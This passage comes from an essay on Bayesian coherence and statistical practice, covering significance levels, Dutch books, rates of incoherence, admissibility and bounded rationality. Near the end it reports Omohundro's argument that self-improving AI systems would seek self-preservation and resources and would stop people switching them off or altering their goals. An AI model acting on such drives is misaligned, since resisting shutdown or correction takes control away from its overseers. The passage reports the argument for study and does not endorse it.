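which averages 0.625 over the two sides of the coin.

She could instead use the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable her reading is if the quantity is 1 as it is if the quantity is 0. For a reading x and standard deviation σ, the ratio is exp((x − 0.5)/σ²). Suppose she rejects 0 whenever it exceeds 2.37, whichever instrument she used:

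| Rule | Instrument | Rejects 0 above | Level | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent each time | Coarse | 1.645 | 5.0% | 26.0% |
| 5 percent each time | Fine | 0.411 | 5.0% | 99.1% |
| 5 percent each time | Average | | 5.0% | 62.5% |
| Common cutoff | Coarse | 1.362 | 8.7% | 35.9% |
| Common cutoff | Fine | 0.554 | 1.3% | 96.3% |
| Common cutoff | Average | | 5.0% | 66.1% |

In a thousand experiments where the quantity is 1, she can expect to detect it 661 times instead of 625, and she raises no more false alarms on average when it is 0.

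The gain is possible because a fixed 5 percent level trades missed detections against false alarms at different rates on the two instruments. On the coarse instrument, the likelihood ratio at the cutoff is 3.14, so relaxing the test slightly adds about 3.1 detections for each extra false alarm (given equal numbers of experiments with each true value). On the fine instrument the ratio is only 0.24, so tightening the test slightly loses about a quarter of a detection for each false alarm avoided. If she allows one more false alarm with the coarse instrument and one fewer with the fine one, she gains nearly three detections with no increase in total false alarms. She can keep making such swaps until the two ratios are equal, which happens at the common cutoff.

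The 5 percent test also gives an odd result with the fine instrument. She rejects 0 after a reading of 0.42, even though that reading is 3.6 times as probable if the quantity is 0 as if it is 1. Defenders of significance tests can reply that rejecting 0 need not mean accepting 1, and that in real research the true value might be 0.4.

But a similar conflict arises when many values are possible. *A Statistical Paradox* (Lindley, 1957) showed that a result can be significant at 5 percent while the hypothesis it rejects has a posterior probability of 95 percent. Suppose a Bayesian assigns a probability of one half to the mean being exactly 0, and spreads the other half over a normal distribution around 0 with the same standard deviation as a single observation. If the result from 17,000 observations is just significant, she will be 95 percent sure that the mean is 0. Her conclusion depends on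 how widely she spreads the second half, the kind of choice that made Efron wary of priors.

Cox drew almost the opposite lesson from his example. He granted that letting the level vary is appropriate for someone who wants a rule with good long-run properties. But he thought a scientist who wants to know what she can learn from her actual reading should ignore the instrument she didn't use and apply the usual 5 percent test to the one she did. Mayo's *66 Years of Cox's (1958) Chestnut* (2024) repeats a joke about people who don't ignore the unused instrument. A frequentist tosses a coin to choose between a perfect scale and one that is right half the time. She gets the bad scale and reports that her method is right 75 percent of the time.

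A coherent statistician can agree with Cox that the coin should not matter. Her cutoff depends on her prior and on how bad she thinks each error is, so it would be the same with a biased coin or no coin. She disagrees only about using 5 percent for both instruments. Cox also noted that methods based on the likelihood ratio alone avoid the difficulty, because the ratio is the same whether or not one takes the coin into account.

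### Measuring the rate of incoherence

De Finetti's theory classifies people as coherent or incoherent but doesn't measure how incoherent they are. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) proposed a scale based on how much an incoherent person can be made to lose for certain. They divided the loss by the amount at stake, because doubling every bet doubles the loss without making the person any less coherent.

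Statisticians don't usually offer odds on their hypotheses, so Schervish and colleagues inferred the odds from preferences between tests. They used the same two values, 0 and 1, and counted either error as a loss of 1. Suppose a statistician prefers the 5 percent test to the 10 percent test when the standard deviation is 1. By switching from 10 to 5 percent, she lowers her probability of error by 0.05 if the quantity is 0 and raises it by 0.13 if the quantity is 1. In effect, she is betting that the quantity is 0, risking 0.13 to gain 0.05. At those odds, she would pay about 72.2p for a ticket that returns £1 if the quantity is 0.

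When the standard deviation is 2, she prefers the 5 percent test to the 1 percent test. Choosing the 5 percent test raises her probability of error by 0.04 if the quantity is 0 and lowers it by 0.092 if the quantity is 1. She is now betting against 0, which amounts to selling the same ticket for about 69.8p.

Anyone who buys a ticket for 72.2p and sells it for 69.8p loses 2.4p whatever the quantity turns out to be. Her stake is the most she could lose on each bet separately, which is 72.2p on the ticket she buys and 30.2p on the one she sells, or £1.02 in all. Her rate of guaranteed loss is therefore about 2.4 percent.

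An opponent can do better by choosing other trades. For two simple hypotheses, each 5 percent test is the best possible test for exactly one prior. With a standard deviation of 1, the likelihood ratio at the cutoff is 3.14, which is the right cutoff for someone whose odds on 0 are 3.14 to 1, or a probability of 0.759. With a standard deviation of 2, the implied probability is 0.668. Schervish and colleagues proved that if the two implied probabilities are p and q, with p the larger, the highest rate of guaranteed loss is

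(p − q) / (1 + p − q),

which is 8.3 percent here. This is the rate of incoherence. It depends partly on whose stake one divides by. In *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models for Degrees of Incoherence* (1999), the same three statisticians also measured the opponent's profit against the opponent's own stake, which would make the figure 10 percent.

The formula also shows how the rate varies with the precision of the data. In the table, the statistician has one measurement with a standard deviation of 1 and another with the standard deviation in the first column. For the measurement with a standard deviation of 1, the implied probability of 0 is 0.76. The last two columns give her average power when she uses a 5 percent test each time and when she uses a common cutoff with the same average level.

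| Standard deviation of other measurement | Implied probability of 0 | Rate of incoherence | Average power, 5 percent each time | Average power, common cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 8% | 19.3% | 20.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 2.5% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 36% | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| 0.1 | almost 0 | 43% | 63.0% | 69.5% |

Halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 takes four times as many observations but hardly changes the implied probability, so the 5 percent test is almost coherent over this range. With 16 times as many observations, the implied probability falls sharply, and the statistician tests as if she had been fairly sure all along that the quantity was 1.

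The rate of incoherence greatly overstates what she loses in ordinary work. At a rate of 36 percent, an opponent who could choose her trades would win 36 percent of her stake. Without such an opponent, she loses 3.6 percentage points of statistical power.

Schervish and colleagues found even smaller losses for another classical method. The minimax estimate of a proportion is also the best answer for a different prior at each sample size. They found trades that guarantee a loss when someone uses it with one observation and again with four, but the loss was only about 0.1 percent on a different scale of stakes. (They had not yet worked out which trades would be worst for her.)

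The result is different for the tests researchers use most, which test a mean of exactly 0 against every other value. Schervish and colleagues proved that nobody can inflict a sure loss in the same way on a statistician who uses the standard two-sided test, even if she chooses a different level for each precision. But the only priors that support a fixed level put all their weight on 0 itself, values infinitely close to 0, and values infinitely far from it, and nobody holds such beliefs. Avoiding a sure loss is therefore a weak recommendation for a method, and statisticians who care about coherence have to ask which prior the method implies.

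### Wald's complete class theorem

Each of the 5 percent tests in the coin example is optimal for some prior. Wald's complete class theorem, which connects admissible rules to priors, explains why. A rule's risk is its expected loss in each possible state of the world. One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower in at least one state, and a rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it.

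In the simplest case, with finitely many states and finite losses, every admissible rule is Bayes, meaning that it minimizes expected loss for some prior (Duanmu and Roy, 2016, *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk*). Conversely, every Bayes rule is admissible if its prior gives each state a positive probability.

A graph shows why this is so when there are two states. Each test is a point, with its probability of a false alarm on the horizontal axis and its probability of a missed effect on the vertical axis. The points fill a region without dents, because a statistician can reach any point on the line between two tests by tossing a weighted coin to choose between them. The admissible tests lie along the lower left edge. Each point on this edge has a straight line through it that does not cut into the region. The slope of that line shows how much weight the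 test gives to each state, and these weights are the prior. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) uses the same argument for any finite number of states.

With infinitely many states, the theorem needs further conditions. Admissible rules are still Bayes if the risks vary continuously and the set of states is compact, which for a single number means roughly that its range is bounded and includes its endpoints. Under weaker conditions, an admissible rule may be a limit of Bayes rules without being Bayes itself. For example, if a quantity could be any number, no genuine prior makes the plain average of its measurements the best estimate, but wider and wider priors give estimates as close to that average as one likes.

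Limits of Bayes rules need not be admissible, however. The statistician Charles Stein showed in the 1950s that when someone estimates three or more such quantities together, another rule dominates the plain averages. If the conditions fail, a rule can also be admissible without being Bayes. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) restores the connection without such conditions by using a larger number system, in which a prior can give a state an infinitely small but positive probability. The result is elegant, but it takes the theorem further from priors that a person could believe.

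The theorem explains how statisticians could come close to coherence without meaning to. Suppose they never think about priors, but abandon a method whenever someone finds another that is at least as good in every state and better in some. If they search thoroughly and the theorem's conditions hold, every method they keep will be Bayes or a limit of Bayes methods. A frequentist who cares only about error rates could end up behaving like a Bayesian in each problem she works on.

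But the theorem doesn't determine which prior she should have. In the coin example, never rejecting 0 is an admissible rule, since any rule that sometimes rejects 0 carries some risk of a false alarm. This rule is Bayes for someone already certain of 0, and it is useless for finding anything out. The theorem also applies to only one decision problem at a time. Each 5 percent test is admissible when the scientist has only that instrument, and she can find a better rule only by considering both instruments together. Coherence is a stronger requirement than admissibility in each problem, because it requires the same prior in both.

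### "Scientists don't bet"

Many researchers are unmoved by sure losses because they don't bet on their hypotheses. The philosopher Daniel Malinsky (2015), in *Hypothesis Testing, “Dutch Book” Arguments, and Risk*, largely agrees. He thinks a scientist has a compelling reason to change her methods only if her own commitments lead her to defeat her aims. She doesn't have one just because someone could in theory design a set of losing bets for her.

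Malinsky then looked for a laboratory equivalent of the trades of Schervish and colleagues. To guarantee a loss, an opponent has to multiply each trade by a suitable number, about 5.6 and 7.6 in the ticket example. A bookmaker can sell 5.6 units of a bet, but a scientist can't run a test 5.6 times, and she would learn nothing by repeating it on the same data. The multipliers could be the probabilities of running each test, as with Cox's coin, but statisticians disagree about whether to take such coins into account. Malinsky concluded that the Dutch book gives non-Bayesians no reason to change.

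Even for people who do bet, coherence doesn't guarantee good results. In *Choosing Among Interpretations of Probability*, Kyburg (2013) offered bets to a subjective Bayesian agent and to an agent that used confidence intervals, and found that the confidence-interval agent could do better over a relatively short run. This is consistent with de Finetti's theorem, since a coherent agent avoids a sure loss but can still do badly with a bad prior.

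Malinsky still objected to fixed-level testing. Frequentists already accept that they should prefer one test to another if it has lower risk whatever the truth is. He extended this principle to the total risk of several tests on samples of different sizes and showed, without relying on coin tosses, bets or priors, that fixed-level testing violates it.

The coin example still holds if the scientist uses both instruments and treats each reading as a separate test. If the quantity is 0, she can expect 0.10 false alarms in total under either rule. If it is 1, she can expect 0.75 misses with two 5 percent tests and 0.68 with the common cutoff. A cutoff of 2.6 improves on the two 5 percent tests in both respects, with an average level of 4.3 percent and average power of 64 percent. Her only commitment is to make fewer errors overall, which frequentists share.

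This argument holds only if both tests concern the same hypothesis. Suppose instead that the coarse instrument measures a quantity whose true value is 0, and the fine instrument measures an unrelated quantity whose true value is 1. The scientist can then expect 0.06 errors in total with 5 percent tests and 0.12 with the common cutoff, so neither rule is better in every case. A coherent person could also consider 0 likely for one quantity and unlikely for the other. The argument extends to a whole field only if hypotheses tested with little data are true about as often as those tested with a lot. This may not hold if, for instance, researchers save their largest studies for effects they already expect to find. Even then, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the difference justified exactly 5 percent everywhere.

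Malinsky's own example, particle physics, avoids this problem because the hypothesis stays the same while the data accumulate. Journals in the field generally require a "five sigma" result, a significance level of about 3 in 10 million, before physicists may claim to have observed a new particle. Two teams at the Large Hadron Collider met this standard for the Higgs boson in 2012 and went on collecting data for years. Malinsky argues that physicists could do better by making the significance level depend on the amount of data. He adds that they already report how far their results exceed the threshold, so readers can apply another standard.

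Someone could object, as Cox would have, that most significance tests are not decisions. Cox distinguished between inference, which is about what someone can justifiably say from the data, and decision, in which he thought it irrational to ignore prior knowledge and the consequences of error. On this view, adding up errors across studies misses the purpose of a significance test. The objection defends a scientist who reports how strongly her data conflict with a hypothesis and leaves the verdict to others, but not a journal that publishes results with p-values below 5 percent and rejects the rest, since its editors are making decisions.

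### How much practice gives up

The loss in the coin example is modest when measured in data. A laboratory that kept the 5 percent test could raise its average power to 66.1 percent by collecting 46 percent more data for the coarse measurement. If the fine measurement is an average of 16 coarse ones, this adds less than 3 percent to the laboratory's total data.

Statisticians would also find it hard to notice such a loss from experience. To distinguish a power of 66.1 percent from one of 62.5 percent with reasonable confidence, they would have to follow about 2,800 real effects under each rule and find out afterwards that the effects were real. Fixed-level testing could therefore survive for decades among people who would have dropped it if they had seen the loss, so its long use is weak evidence that it is the best rule available.

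Savage attributed the success of frequentist methods to accident and approximation, and calculations for simple tests partly support this. When one study has four times as much data as another, the 5 percent test behaves much like a coherent test with a prior of about 0.77, and it loses less than a tenth of a percentage point of power. The loss grows as the amounts of data differ more, which is what we would expect if coherence were a real standard that statisticians met only roughly.

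The losses are errors that frequentists themselves want to avoid, which favours the view that coherence theory is right about fixed levels over the view that it misdescribes good testing. But the usual explanation of the neglect, that the theory is too hard to follow, doesn't fit this case well. *Blending Bayesian and Classical Tools to Define Optimal Sample-Size-Dependent Significance Levels* (2019) recommends keeping the p-value and choosing the level for each sample size by minimizing a weighted sum of the two error probabilities. For simple hypotheses like those in the coin example, this takes a few lines of code. More likely, researchers had little to gain by changing and journals expected a 5 percent level.

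The repair also requires much less than Savage wanted. The best cutoff for the likelihood ratio is the prior odds on the hypothesis multiplied by the ratio of the loss from a false alarm to the loss from a missed effect. A statistician who settles on 2.37 may think the hypothesis fairly probable or false alarms especially harmful. She can avoid the loss from fixed-level testing without saying which, so that loss gives her no reason to state a personal prior or a utility, the two parts of the theory that statisticians have neglected most.

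## Whether the idealizations can be approximated

A statistician can repair fixed-level testing without adopting the rest of coherence theory, but the impracticality reading requires more than isolated repairs. If coherence is the right ideal and merely too hard to reach, people who fall short should still benefit from using it as a guide. Physicists use ideals this way. A student who ignores friction gets nearly the right speed for a steel ball rolling down a ramp and can correct the small error afterwards. But an engineer can't design brakes by ignoring friction, because brakes depend on it.

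Coherence theory makes four main idealizations about people: they know everything their beliefs imply, they have a complete list of possibilities, their degrees of belief are exact, and their preferences are complete. Each assumption is harmless in some problems, like ignoring friction on the ramp, but in others it removes what makes the problem hard.

### Knowing everything one's beliefs imply

A coherent person is logically omniscient, meaning she is certain of every logical and mathematical truth. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) starts from a 1967 passage in which Savage raised this difficulty. He imagined someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking.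 He suspected that allowing for it would lead to a paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

The philosopher Ian Hacking pointed out that the problem arises for every kind of logical consequence. His solution was to count as possible whatever a person does not know to be false. Someone who has not computed the digit can then give each of the ten values a probability of 10 percent. Seidenfeld and colleagues ask what would remain of the distinction between coherent and incoherent beliefs if each person decided what is possible. A man who had not noticed that rain and no rain exclude each other could give each a probability of 60 percent and claim to be coherent.

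The British statistician I. J. Good accepted that probabilities can change through thought alone, as a chess player's do when she analyses a position. He also imagined a "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant whom the statistician instructs to hide information from her. In Seidenfeld and colleagues' example, the assistant picks random points in a circle and reports only how many land in a certain region. This region is the largest square that fits in the circle, so the proportion approaches 2/π. The statistician treats it as an ordinary unknown proportion and learns about it by Bayes' theorem. After ten quadrillion points, the assistant can report that the statistician's probabilities make it almost certain that the sixth decimal of π is 2. But this works only because the assistant knows the geometry that the statistician has agreed to ignore, and Good gave no general method for deciding what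 to hide.

The most developed answer is *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Their algorithm sets prices for bets on mathematical statements and revises them every day. They proved that no reasonably fast computer program betting against it can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This condition is weaker than de Finetti's, because the algorithm can still lose some money, but its prices become coherent in the limit. If no fast program can find a pattern in the digits of π, the algorithm learns to give each possible value of a remote digit a probability of about 10 percent long before it could compute the digit.

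This supports the impracticality reading, because a reasoner who avoids unlimited losses ends up approaching coherence. However, the algorithm is far too slow to use, and the theorem does not guarantee good prices on any particular day. Assuming omniscience is harmless for the biologist with her red-eyed flies, since she can work through the logic in a few minutes. The assumption does not help a mathematician deciding whether to spend five years on a conjecture, because a coherent person would already know whether the conjecture was true.

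### A complete list of possibilities

Bayes' theorem redistributes probability among hypotheses already considered, and it can never raise a probability from zero. Sumpter (2026), in *Coherence, charity and triangulation in statistical modelling*, gives the example of someone who estimates a football team's chance of scoring with its next shot as the share of its earlier shots that went in. If the first two shots miss, she concludes that the third cannot go in. Her forecast is absurd, but it breaks no rule of probability, so she needs something besides coherence to see that she should change the model. Sumpter thinks that the most important uncertainty is often about which models to consider.

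The economist Ken Binmore argued in *Rational Decisions* (2009) that Savage's theory is correct only in small worlds, where a person can imagine every piece of evidence she might receive, decide how she would respond to each, and adjust her responses until they are consistent. She does the real thinking in advance, and afterward she uses Bayes' theorem only to look up the response she prepared. Binmore considered the worlds of macroeconomics and high finance too large for this. If he is right, each reading of the statisticians' neglect is correct for some of their problems.

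Flood planning for London suggests that people can find it difficult to agree on which small world to use, though Savage hoped they usually would agree. Rougier and Crucifix (2014), in *Uncertainty in climate science and climate policy*, consider how high the water in the Thames Estuary might rise by 2100. A detailed climate simulator has more than a hundred uncertain parameters, and nobody knows how to represent all the relevant ecosystems. Scientists often give probabilities that assume the simulator is correct, but a planner can't use these because she has to prepare for the real estuary. Rougier and Crucifix still want scientists to be coherent, but they treat the probability calculus as a model of reasoning, whose results should inform a judgement about the real world but not replace it.

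Savage also assumed that if a person could learn that something is true, she could instead learn that it is false. Borhani and Green (2018), in *A Parsimonious Theory of Evidence-Based Choice*, think one should have to prove this. A paleontologist who has found 21 Neanderthal skeletons in a valley could learn by digging that at least 30 Neanderthals lived there, but not that fewer than 30 did. Borhani and Green show that with evidence of this kind, a person's choices can satisfy a version of the sure-thing principle without fitting expected utility for any probabilities and utilities. The usual result holds if the possible states of evidence form a tree, with only one path to each, as when a doctor orders tests in a fixed sequence. They conclude that expected utility is sound in a wide class of practical problems, but that it does not define rational choice.

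Defenders of coherence could try to include every hypothesis from the start. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a prior that covers every pattern a computer program can generate and gives more weight to shorter programs. Using this prior would make the list of hypotheses far more complete, but it would mean assuming even more computing power, because no computer can calculate the prior exactly.

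### Exact degrees of belief

Suppose a patient has to decide whether to have a dangerous operation. Savage's axioms imply that she has an exact probability of surviving it, which she could find by comparing survival with long sequences of coin tosses. In *The Measurement of Belief*, Suppes (1974) doubted that thinking about coins would help her. He distinguished axioms of rationality from "structure axioms", which concern what a person's surroundings contain. Savage needed a structure axiom to get exact probabilities, and a patient can lack an endless supply of coin tosses to consider without being irrational.

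Suppes proposed a version with a fixed number of tosses. Three tosses of a fair coin have eight equally likely results. If the patient considers survival more likely than getting one of six particular results but less likely than getting one of seven, her probability lies between 75 and 87.5 percent, and her judgments don't support a more precise figure.

When Suppes read his paper to a meeting of statisticians and psychologists in London, some of them defended exact numbers. Cedric Smith pointed out that physicists define temperature by an ideal heat engine, but people measure it with ordinary thermometers. Lindley compared coherence theory to Newton's, which nobody rejects just because we can't use it to predict the whole future of the universe. Suppes replied that physicists also have a theory of approximation and error for their measurements, and that a theory of belief needs one too.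 He also suspected a deeper difference between beliefs and physical quantities. A table has a length before anyone measures it, but people often construct a belief when someone asks for it, and a slightly different question can produce a different belief, in which case there is no exact number to approximate.

The argument from sure loss does not require exactness either. De Finetti assumed that a person would buy and sell a bet at the same price. Smith proved in 1961 that a person with separate buying and selling prices is safe from a Dutch book, provided that these are the lowest and highest values in a suitable set of coherent probabilities. Someone who would pay up to 75p for a ticket that pays £1 if an event occurs, and sell it for no less than 87.5p, can decline to trade in between. Walley's lower and upper probabilities are prices of this kind.

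Whether an exact number matters depends on the decision. The cook with the doubtful egg should switch from the bowl to the saucer when the risk reaches 12.5 percent. If she puts the risk somewhere between 2 and 8 percent, she should use the bowl, and treating the risk as exactly 5 percent doesn't change that. If her range is 5 to 20 percent, her choice depends on which exact number she picks, although she has no reason to pick one over another.

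Vague beliefs have a drawback too. Someone who refuses to rule out any prior, however extreme, can't learn from data, because for any conclusion she can find a prior that still supports it. She has to exclude some priors, and the evidence may not determine which.

### Complete preferences

In *Utility Theory Without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), the mathematician Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms of utility theory. He showed that a person who satisfies the other axioms still has a utility function of a weaker kind. If she prefers A to B, then A has the higher expected utility, but A can also have the higher expected utility when she does not prefer it.

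Later theorists described such a person with several utility functions, and said that she prefers one option to another only if all the functions agree. Suppose someone with job offers in Leeds and Lisbon can't decide how much she cares about money. If she gives it a lot of weight, Leeds scores 10 and Lisbon 8. If she gives it less, Leeds scores 7 and Lisbon 9. Another £5 in Leeds raises both of its scores slightly, but the two functions still disagree, so she still prefers neither job. Savage's test for indifference ruled this out, but a description with several utility functions allows it.

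Assuming complete preferences is harmless if she would be happy to toss a coin. It is not harmless for a health service that has to compare longer lives with less pain, since deciding how to weigh them is most of the work. England's health service has a common unit for this, the QALY, but researchers and officials had to construct it, and they could have chosen another. (Whether gaps in preferences leave an agent open to exploitation is a central dispute about AI.)

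### How hard it is to compute an answer

Even a person with an exact prior and complete preferences has to calculate the consequences. When Suppes ran experiments on belief, he found that just checking for coherence soon became unmanageable. Ten basic outcomes can be combined into 1,024 events, which makes more than 500,000 pairs to compare, and full coherence also requires comparing larger groups of events.

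Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. These networks are diagrams that show how each of many uncertain quantities depends directly on a few others. NP-hard means that a fast method for every network would also solve a huge family of puzzles for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists. The proof works because one can translate a logic puzzle into a Bayesian network by treating each unknown in the puzzle as a coin toss. The probability that the tosses satisfy all the puzzle's conditions is above zero only if the puzzle has a solution.

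Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating a probability in light of evidence is also NP-hard. A program that always answers "50 percent" is never wrong by more than 50 percentage points, and guaranteeing any smaller error is too hard in general. In *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011), Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued that psychologists who claim the brain performs Bayesian inference can't avoid this problem by adding the word "approximately". They have to explain which features of the situations people face make the calculation manageable.

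These theorems concern the worst cases in a very broad class. Dagum and Luby later found a method that is fast when no probability in the network is extremely close to zero, at least with few observations. Statisticians also choose models that their software can handle, and MCMC often gives them good answers. So the theorems don't explain why statisticians neglected coherence. They also give no reason to prefer rival methods, since any method that guaranteed the same answers would be just as slow. But they do show that a somewhat faster computer won't always bring a reasoner somewhat closer to the ideal.

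### Partial corrections

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster explained in 1956 why moving partway towards an ideal can do harm. According to their theory of the second best, if one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting more of the others may make things worse. For example, breaking up a monopoly usually helps consumers. But if the monopolist pollutes a river and nobody can tax or limit the pollution, the extra production after the breakup may do more harm than good.

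The same can happen with beliefs. Suppose a patient has exactly one of three diseases, and the evidence supports a probability of one third for each. His doctor assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which are coherent but fit the evidence badly. She then reviews the first disease and corrects its probability to 0.333. Now the three add up to 0.833. Suppose she sells a ticket on each disease that pays £1 if the patient has it, and prices each ticket at her probability for that disease. She collects 83.3p and has to pay out £1 whichever disease he has, so she is certain to lose 16.7p.

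Yet it isn't obvious that she is worse off. Before the correction, an opponent who knew the evidence could have sold her the first ticket for 50p and bought the other two from her for 20p and 30p. He would have gained 33.3p on average, although he would have lost £1 if the patient had the first disease. The correction halves her expected loss to such an opponent but makes the loss certain. If a sure loss is the mark of irrationality, she has become less rational, even though her beliefs are closer to the evidence.

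Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel replied to this kind of worry in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017) and *Why Be (Approximately) Coherent?* (2018). They showed that, on suitable measures, some routes towards coherence bring benefits all along the way. In this example, the doctor should raise all three numbers by the same amount:

| Step | Degrees of belief | Sum | Sure loss | Squared distance from the evidence |
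|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original beliefs | 0.500, 0.200, 0.300 | 1.000 | none | 0.047 |
| First one corrected | 0.333, 0.200, 0.300 | 0.833 | 16.7p | 0.019 |
| Halfway to coherence | 0.361, 0.228, 0.328 | 0.917 | 8.3p | 0.012 |
| Nearest coherent beliefs | 0.389, 0.256, 0.356 | 1.000 | none | 0.010 |

On the last two steps, her sure loss shrinks. Her beliefs also become more accurate whichever disease the patient has, if we measure accuracy by the squared difference between each degree of belief and the truth. She could instead restore coherence by raising the first number back to 0.5, but that would make her less accurate if the patient had either of the other diseases.

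This reply strengthens the impracticality reading, because it shows that one can be better off closer to the ideal without ever reaching it. But the doctor has to know which way to move. The direction is obvious with three diseases that exclude one another, but with hundreds of beliefs linked by logic, even checking whether they are coherent is another problem for which nobody has a fast general method.

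Seidenfeld and colleagues found another case where following part of the theory helps someone who falls short of the rest. Suppose the doctor still holds 0.333, 0.2 and 0.3 for the three diseases, and has to price a bet on the third that is called off if the patient has the second. Bayes' rule gives 0.3 / (0.333 + 0.3), or about 0.47. They proved that she can add this price to her others without increasing her rate of guaranteed loss. They also showed that someone who starts with an incoherent prior and keeps applying Bayes' rule to new data will become coherent and find the truth in the long run, under certain conditions, including that she considered the true hypothesis from the start.

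### Choosing a good program

The strongest repair of the impracticality reading changes what the theory evaluates. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian asked which program a machine should run, given how fast it is and what it will face. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that the machine can run has a higher expected utility. In symbols, the best program is

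l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that machine M can run,

where V is the expected utility of running l on M in the environment E.

Suppose a machine sorts letters that arrive once a second. A fast program reads 90 percent of addresses correctly. A slower one reads 99 percent correctly but takes three seconds per letter, so it misses two out of every three. Out of 100 letters, the fast program sorts 90 correctly and the slower one sorts 33. The fast program is better for this machine, even though it makes more mistakes per letter it reads.

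This definition also avoids the paradox that Savage feared. If someone has to calculate whether further thought is worth the effort, she should first ask whether that calculation is worth the effort, and so on without end. In Russell and Subramanian's theory, the designer compares the programs, so the chosen program only has to run.

Psychologists such as Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply the idea to people and call it resource-rational analysis. *One and Done?* (2014), by Edward Vul and colleagues, concerns people who decide by imagining a few possible outcomes instead of calculating probabilities. Suppose one of two options is right with a probability of 70 percent. A person who imagines one outcome, drawn with the right probabilities, and acts on it will be correct 58 percent of the time. If she imagines three and follows the majority, she will be correct 61 percent of the time. If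 acting takes ten seconds and imagining an outcome takes one, she makes about 3.2 correct decisions a minute with one outcome, 2.8 with three, and 3.0 by guessing. Imagining one outcome is the best of these policies, although it makes her choose the less likely option 30 percent of the time.

An observer would call this reasoner incoherent, since she often answers the same question in different ways. Expected utility still explains why her method is good, but from the designer's point of view. The repair therefore keeps expected utility as a standard for judging methods and gives up the claim that a good reasoner's own beliefs and choices must be coherent. A statistician who always used the same significance test might even be following the best method for someone with her time and training.

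Someone still has to supply the designer's probabilities and utilities, and finding the best program may be harder than solving the original problem. There is also a danger of excusing any mistake by assuming that avoiding it would have taken too much thought. In a reply published with Suppes's paper, the psychologist Amos Tversky passed on a report about fighter pilots in the Pacific during the Second World War. They needed armour-piercing shells on about two thirds of missions and incendiary shells on the rest, but could not tell in advance which a mission would require. They should always have taken armour-piercing shells, but they took the two kinds in a ratio of two to one. If they chose at random in that ratio, they had the right shells on about 56 percent of missions instead of 67 percent. Their lives depended on this choice and they could have worked out a policy beforehand, so the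 effort of thinking is not a convincing excuse.

### Holes in practice and in theory

Some Bayesians have concluded that the resources needed to apply the theory only partly explain the gap between the theory and its use. In *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, Yao and Gelman (2020) list several places where Bayesian inference goes wrong in practice. One is the flat prior, which treats all sizes of an effect as equally likely. Suppose a study finds a positive effect only one standard error above zero, a result researchers usually regard as noise. With a flat prior, the probability that the true effect is positive is 84 percent, so a Bayesian should bet on it at odds of 5 to 1. Yao and Gelman think anyone who regularly made such bets would go broke.

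A different problem is that people may not be able to state their personal priors reliably. Yao and Gelman ask why, if people could reliably write down their beliefs before seeing the data, they couldn't do the same afterwards. People need Bayes' theorem because they can't work out in their heads what to believe after seeing the data, which is also a reason to doubt the priors they start from.

The hole that matters most for coherence is that a statistician cannot give a prior at the start to models she has not yet thought of. She uses a model until it fails, builds a better one to deal with the problem she had not foreseen, and uses that until it fails too. Yao and Gelman call this "Cantor's corner", after the proof that any list of real numbers leaves some out. They add that an AI system for analysing data would be in the same position and would need a separate part to look for faults in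 its models. Its conclusions as a whole would not follow from any single prior, so they would not be coherent.

Yao and Gelman end by suggesting that holes in practice may point to a hole in the theory, "if theoretical statistics indeed is the theory of applied statistics". This is more convincing for some holes than for others. Coherence theory never recommended flat priors to people who know better, so using one in that case is a mistake that more care would fix. If effects are typically about as large as the standard error, a prior that reflects this lowers the 84 percent to 76 percent and makes the bet more reasonable. But care would not fix Cantor's corner, because a statistician cannot list the models that she has yet to think of.

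Even so, Yao and Gelman don't recommend giving up Bayesian methods, and they reject the old complaint that these are too impractical to use. They call a model "a tool for learning, not a suicide pact". If a conclusion looks absurd, the statistician should find the assumption that led to it. Coherence helps because it requires her to work out what her assumptions imply, which lets her see what is wrong with them. She then changes her prior after seeing the data, which a fully coherent person would never have to do.

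## The argument that capable AI agents will become coherent

Some AI researchers expect machines to reach the coherence that people at best approximate. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in a 2007 talk, which his company published (Self-Aware Systems, 2007). AI systems at the time used neural networks, evolutionary algorithms, theorem-provers and many other methods, but he expected self-improvement to make them all alike. He thought a system that could rewrite itself would remove whatever made it lose resources, and would end up maximizing expected utility.

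In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), Omohundro added that such systems would share four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he argued that almost all of them would protect their utility functions from modification. The argument matters for AI safety because an agent that maximizes expected utility usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goals, since it would then achieve less of what it values now.

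### From avoiding losses to expected utility

Omohundro's simplest example, as Arbital's *Coherence theorems* retells it, is someone with circular preferences among three cities, who wastes a lot of money on taxis. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, extended the idea from circular preferences to expected utility as a whole. He described a large family of theorems as pointing to one conclusion: if no probabilities and utilities fit an agent's behaviour, the agent must be following a dominated strategy somewhere. The convergence claim then needs two premises:

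1. An agent whose choices do not fit expected utility will follow a dominated strategy in some situations.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will not follow dominated strategies.

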